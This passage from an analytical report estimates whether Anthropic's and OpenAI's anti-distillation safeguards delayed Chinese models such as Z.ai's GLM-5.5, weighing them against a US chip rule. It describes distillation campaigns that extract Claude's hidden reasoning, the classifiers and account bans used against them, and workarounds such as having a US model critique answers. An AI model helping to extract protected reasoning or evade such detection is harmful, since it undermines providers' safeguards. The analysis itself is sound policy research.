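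That result counts against a large effect from the access rules, but it shows only where K3 stood in July, not how each lag had changed. A proper test would compare several Chinese releases from before and after a rule on the same coding and maths benchmarks. It would also have to account for developers' priorities. A developer that expects to lose access to Claude might put extra work into coding beforehand because its customers pay for coding, and this would hide the effect of losing access.

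The limits on reasoning traces should instead hurt performance more in hard maths, and K3's weak result on FrontierMath fits that. But Chinese developers' models may always have been weaker at research-level maths, so this comparison also needs scores from before the limits.

### Comparing laboratories

Another option is to compare Chinese developers by how much they used Claude. In the three campaigns that Anthropic exposed in February 2026, MiniMax used Claude the most by far and DeepSeek the least. Their models had similar scores at the time, so comparing their later scores might help isolate the effect of API restrictions.

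| Developer | Models compared | Change in ECI | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | M2.5 (12 February) to M3 (1 June) | +1.0 | 3 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (27 January) to K3 (16 July) | +9.1 | 20 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 (1 December 2025) to V4 Pro (13 August) | +8.7 | 12 |

MiniMax, the heaviest user, barely improved, as we would expect if losing accounts hurt the heaviest user most. But Moonshot, the second-heaviest user, improved fastest. Moonshot and DeepSeek had also gone back to using Claude on a large scale by the summer. MiniMax's scores are also unusually uncertain, with a 90% interval for M3 of 143.4 to 150.5. With only three developers to compare, any one of these problems would be enough to undermine this pattern.

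Use of Claude is also an incomplete measure of how much a developer relied on US models, because a developer that hardly used Claude might have relied on GPT or Gemini. Wildeford and Bearman point out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI and Google published evidence of distillation campaigns at about the same time as Anthropic. A developer may also distil heavily because it has little compute, in which case its later models could disappoint with or without a restriction.

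These designs would work better on a restriction that suddenly cut off most of the data. Such a restriction may have arrived in the second half of 2026. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's claim that its new safeguards have, on early evidence, cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around its safeguards. The overseas chip rule followed in November, so developers training models that winter may have lost access to both Claude and rented chips. Comparing skills offers the best chance of separating the two causes, if analysts choose the benchmarks before those models come out.

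## Testing the strongest claimed case: the delayed GLM-5.5

On 26 November 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against distillation had slowed Chinese AI development. Its main example was GLM-5.5, a flagship model that Z.ai had planned to release that month. The report is the most direct evidence so far that losing US training data held up a major Chinese model. But that evidence comes from one unnamed person, and the safeguards can probably explain a delay of only one or two months.

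### What Reuters' sources said

The table lists each claim and the cause its source gave. It draws on the copy in The Business Times and a fuller French translation, Boursorama's *EN EXCLUSIVITÉ-Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques*.

| Claim | Who made it | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai planned GLM-5.5 for November and had not released it | Two people | None |
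| Better safeguards against distillation partly held it up | One of the two | Safeguards |
| Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the launch could slip to early 2027 or later | The same person | The new US chip rule |
| Moonshot's wait between major releases could grow from six months to 12 or more | One person | Complete loss of overseas computing |
| Safeguards also slowed Moonshot's work | Another person | Safeguards |

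Reuters' general statement about Chinese AI therefore relies on one source for each company. Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot immediately responded to Reuters. Both sources may well be right, but anyone close to a late project has a reason to blame the delay on outside causes.

The word "partly" also allows for ordinary engineering trouble. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. A developer training a model four times as large could easily fall a month or two behind schedule even with unlimited access to Claude.

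The feared 12-month wait for Moonshot's K4 is a forecast about the effect of the chip rule. The rule affects Moonshot badly because the company rents its training compute and prefers foreign suppliers. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace, K4 would arrive in about January 2027. It was not late when Reuters published its report, but one of the sources thought it might slip to the middle of 2027.

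The claim that safeguards slowed Moonshot is also hard to reconcile with the company's own account. In July it told the newspaper National Business Daily that K3's gains came from original changes to the architecture, not from distillation. If distillation contributed nothing to Moonshot's models, losing it could not have slowed the next one. So if safeguards did slow Moonshot, either its denial was incomplete or it came to depend more on US models after K3.

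### What changed in the safeguards

Anthropic described its defences on 12 October in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). It restricted how Claude's protected reasoning can move between conversations and accounts, and trained two classifiers to recognise attempts to extract that reasoning. It also began linking suspicious activity across accounts to shut down whole networks of accounts at once. The earliest dated change applied to API accounts created from 31 August, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks, to make repeated attempts expensive.

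Anthropic probably didn't adopt these measures for show, since they cost it money and forced some honest developers to rewrite their software. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company says it turned away several trillion tokens of paid traffic.

Anthropic's claimed 90% to 99% cut in distillers' data refers only to the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which fell by a factor of 10 to 100, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The figure leaves out final answers and a coding agent's visible steps, although distillers lose those too when Anthropic closes their accounts.

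The difference between 90% and 99% also matters more than it seems. If a developer used to collect a dataset in $T$ days and the safeguards remove a share $r$ of the flow, the same dataset now takes

$$T' = \frac{T}{1-r}$$

Anthropic's September report described Z.ai using Claude over 17 days in June and July. Collecting the same data at a tenth of that rate would take 170 days, a serious delay. At a hundredth of the rate, it would take 1,700 days, or more than four and a half years, and Z.ai would have to do without the data.

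The 90% to 99% figure comes from Anthropic and covers only the extraction it detects, so it would also look better if distillers had learned to avoid detection.

The best confirmation comes from the Chinese side. On 25 November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described a sudden squeeze on both chips and distillation. According to a summary by the Korean broadcaster SBS, *우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, The Information interviewed researchers at leading Chinese AI companies, founders of training-data start-ups and investors. Employees said it was becoming almost impossible to get a leading US model's full reasoning, and they dated the more aggressive enforcement by Anthropic and OpenAI to September. They have no reason to flatter Anthropic, so it is fairly safe to conclude that access to Claude's reasoning fell that autumn. There was no comparable evidence that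 the earlier restrictions had reduced access.

OpenAI has published less about its defences. On 30 September, it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Chinese developers told The Information that some OpenAI models give worse answers when one account sends too many questions in an hour. They also said US models give shallower answers to suspicious questions, or pass them to a weaker model.

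Those descriptions resemble the covert changes to answers that US security agencies had recommended in a September advisory. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, called this the advisory's most striking proposal. However, the developers were guessing without inside information, and a busy server can also produce a bad answer.

In February, Anthropic called for rapid, coordinated action across the industry. Coordination matters because a developer shut out of Claude can go to the least strict US provider, as developers were doing by November.

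### What Chinese developers used instead

Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models when Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use, according to Reuters' source. The source said the latest releases from Google and Meta had made their models attractive to distil. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to more users on 10 November and began releasing Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. By early December, many Chinese developers were trying to distil these Gemini models.

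These dates suggest a gap in the supply of data for distillation between September and 10 November. A developer that had planned to finish its model with data from Claude or GPT had lost much of its access to them, and the Gemini 4 models that later replaced them were not yet widely available. If Z.ai really meant to release GLM-5.5 in November, it would have been in the late stages of developing the model during this gap. Distilled answers are most useful in those stages, so a delay of some weeks is believable.

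A much longer delay is harder to explain this way, because Z.ai had alternatives. It could still train on answers it had stored before the crackdown, or on Kimi K3's full reasoning, which had been available since July. Chinese companies also found a way to use US models without the hidden reasoning. One employee told The Information that their company has a US model and its own model answer the same question, then asks the US model to criticise the other answer and suggest corrections.

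It isn't clear how well the replacements work. Developers say their gains from Gemini 4 have been limited so far, according to unwire.hk's *傳中國 AI 企業轉向蒸餾 Gemini 4 Google 據報停用可疑帳戶* (2026). They were describing their own attempts, at most about three weeks after Carbon opened up, and nobody has checked the results independently.

Gemini may not stay available either. Google DeepMind is preparing measures beyond its account bans. Google had already reported in September that some extraction campaigns exceeded 100 million prompts and that it was deploying countermeasures to make extracted answers less useful, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning*. If Google's defences become as strict as Anthropic's, Chinese developers will lose more than they did in November.

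### Which delay came first

The chip rule took effect on 19 November, three days after its announcement. Z.ai had not finished training GLM-5.5 by then and hoped to do so by the end of the year. With several weeks of training left, the model was already going to miss a November release, so the first part of the delay began before the rule.

The dates put a rough limit on the effect of the safeguards. A slip from November to 31 December is between one and two months. If the safeguards caused half of that, they delayed Z.ai by two to four weeks. Reuters' source blamed the chip rule for the delay after 31 December, which could be three months or more.

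| Stage | Delay | Cause according to Reuters' source |
|---|---|---|
| November to the end of December 2026 | 1–2 months | Partly the safeguards |
| End of December to the first quarter of 2027 | Up to 3 months | The chip rule |
| After March 2027 | Unknown | The chip rule |

This reading assumes the end of the year was a revised target. If Z.ai had always hoped for November but its real deadline was December, the safeguards may not have delayed GLM-5.5 at all.

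The two causes are also harder to separate by date than they seem. The rule had a 90-day grace period, so Z.ai's rented chips did not have to be switched off on 19 November. But suppliers and customers react to a rule before they have to. Moonshot had reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries. A shortage of chips could also make the loss of distilled data worse, since a developer without Claude has to generate more of its own solutions, which takes chips.

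Z.ai may have had a third problem, because moving a huge training run to unfamiliar chips can cause delays. It has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The data centre should leave Z.ai less exposed to the new rule than Moonshot is.

### Whether a late model means a longer lag

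A late release lengthens the lag only if the model is no better for the wait. Suppose that a model comes out $d$ months late and that its developer uses the time to add $g$ points to its ECI score. With the US frontier rising by 14 points a year, the model's own lag grows by

$$\Delta L = d - \frac{12\,g}{14}$$

If GLM-5.5 comes out two months late with the score it would have had in November, its lag is two months longer. If Z.ai uses those two months to raise the score by 2.3 points, the delay doesn't lengthen the lag. A developer that lost its US data could also release a weaker model on schedule, and the harm would then appear in the model's score rather than its release date.

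A delay at Z.ai also may not affect the national lag. Of the 14 Chinese models that set a record on the ECI between September 2024 and July 2026, Z.ai made one, GLM-5.1, which held the record for 13 days. If GLM-5.5 would not have beaten the best Chinese model in November, its absence did not affect the national lag. Z.ai presumably intended it to beat that model, since it was four times the size of its predecessor.

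GLM-5.4 could make up for part of the delay. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, which is close to GLM-5.5's planned size. If that is true, Z.ai delivered much of what it had promised for November by releasing GLM-5.4. But the claim is the company's own, and large models vary a lot in quality, so matching some of them may not mean much.

Moonshot's forecast is more worrying for China. If one developer sets every Chinese record, trails by $L_0$ months on each release day and releases a model every $I$ months, the average lag over time is

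$$\bar{L} = L_0 + \frac{I}{2}$$

If the lag is 4.9 months on release day, as it was for K3, it averages 7.9 months with six months between major releases and 10.9 months with 12. This overstates the increase, because Moonshot and its rivals release other models in between. K2 Thinking and K2.6 both set Chinese records between Moonshot's major releases, and K3.1 Pro has already followed K3. Moreover, the extra three months would result from losing chips, so they would not be an effect of API restrictions.

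### The gap since September

Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article doesn't give the date or method, so the estimate is hard to compare with the series of Chinese records. At 14 ECI points a year, the gap would be about seven or eight points.

Even taken at face value, GLM-5.3's lag can't be used to measure the effect of the autumn safeguards. On 12 October, Anthropic accused Z.ai of trying to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3, so the model must have had most of its training before the crackdown had time to work. Its lag is closer to a baseline from before the safeguards, against which an analyst could later compare GLM-5.5. It is also no longer than the 6.4-month lag that K3 had reached on the ECI by 1 September, which grew as K3 aged and not because of the new safeguards.

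Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, an 18-point gap that looks more dramatic. Converting that gap to months requires knowing how fast the US frontier rises on the index. The gap is nine months if the frontier rises two points a month, or six months if it rises three. The better method is to find the first US model to reach 47 on the current version of the index and count the months from its release, but this requires rescoring older models.

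Tom's Hardware attributes the longer lag to the index's recent change of tests and a jump in the capability of US models. Neither would be an effect of the safeguards.

### Where "nine months" comes from

The nine-month figure comes from a source who told The Information that people at DeepSeek put the current gap with the best US model at three to six months, and thought it could grow to nine if US companies blocked distillation completely. That estimate did not include the chip rule, but Tom's Hardware's headline attributes the figure to both the rule and a block on distillation, so readers could easily mistake a conditional projection for a forecast of their combined effect.

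DeepSeek's people apparently believe that a complete block would add three to six months. No such block was in place by December, when developers were still collecting answers from Gemini. Their estimate is much higher than the three weeks to two months suggested earlier as the delay from losing US teachers, and they know their own training far better than an outsider can. If they assumed that DeepSeek could learn from K3 instead, the lower range is probably wrong. But The Information's source gave no method, so DeepSeek may simply have counted everything it gains from US models.

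A nine-month lag on the ECI would not prove the projection right either. The index already had Chinese models 9.5 months behind in January 2026, the day before Kimi K2.5 came out. Its September lag was also 6.4 months, higher than DeepSeek's figure of three to six months, so a rise to nine would be an increase of 2.6 months, less than DeepSeek predicted.

### What GLM-5.5's date and score would show

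The next table shows how many months behind GLM-5.5 would be on release day, for three possible release dates and two possible scores. The scores are those of GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June.

| Release date | Level with GPT-5.4 Pro (ECI 158.6) | Level with Claude Fable 5 (ECI 162.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2026, as planned | 8.9 | 5.7 |
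| 31 December 2026 | 9.9 | 6.7 |
| 31 March 2027 | 12.8 | 9.7 |

The four-point difference in score changes the lag by about three months, almost as much as a four-month delay. A model released in March that matched Fable 5 would be less than a month further behind than one released on time that matched GPT-5.4 Pro. The release date alone will therefore be weak evidence of whether Z.ai fell behind.

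If GLM-5.5 does turn out to be further behind than GLM-5.3 was, the longer lag won't by itself show the cause, but scores on individual skills would help identify it. The autumn safeguards, like the earlier limits on reasoning traces, should hurt hard maths and science more than agentic coding, whereas a chip shortage should hurt all of these. An analyst would have to compare GLM-5.5's pattern of scores with GLM-5.3's on the same benchmarks.

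ByteDance offers another comparison because its founder banned distillation in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). If the ban held, ByteDance had no distilled data to lose in the autumn of 2026, but the chip rule applies to both it and Z.ai. A longer lag for GLM-5.5 but not for ByteDance's next flagship would suggest that the safeguards caused the delay, while the same delay at both companies would suggest that chips did. ByteDance is far larger and may be able to absorb a chip shortage that Z.ai can't, so this comparison would also need support from the results on individual skills.
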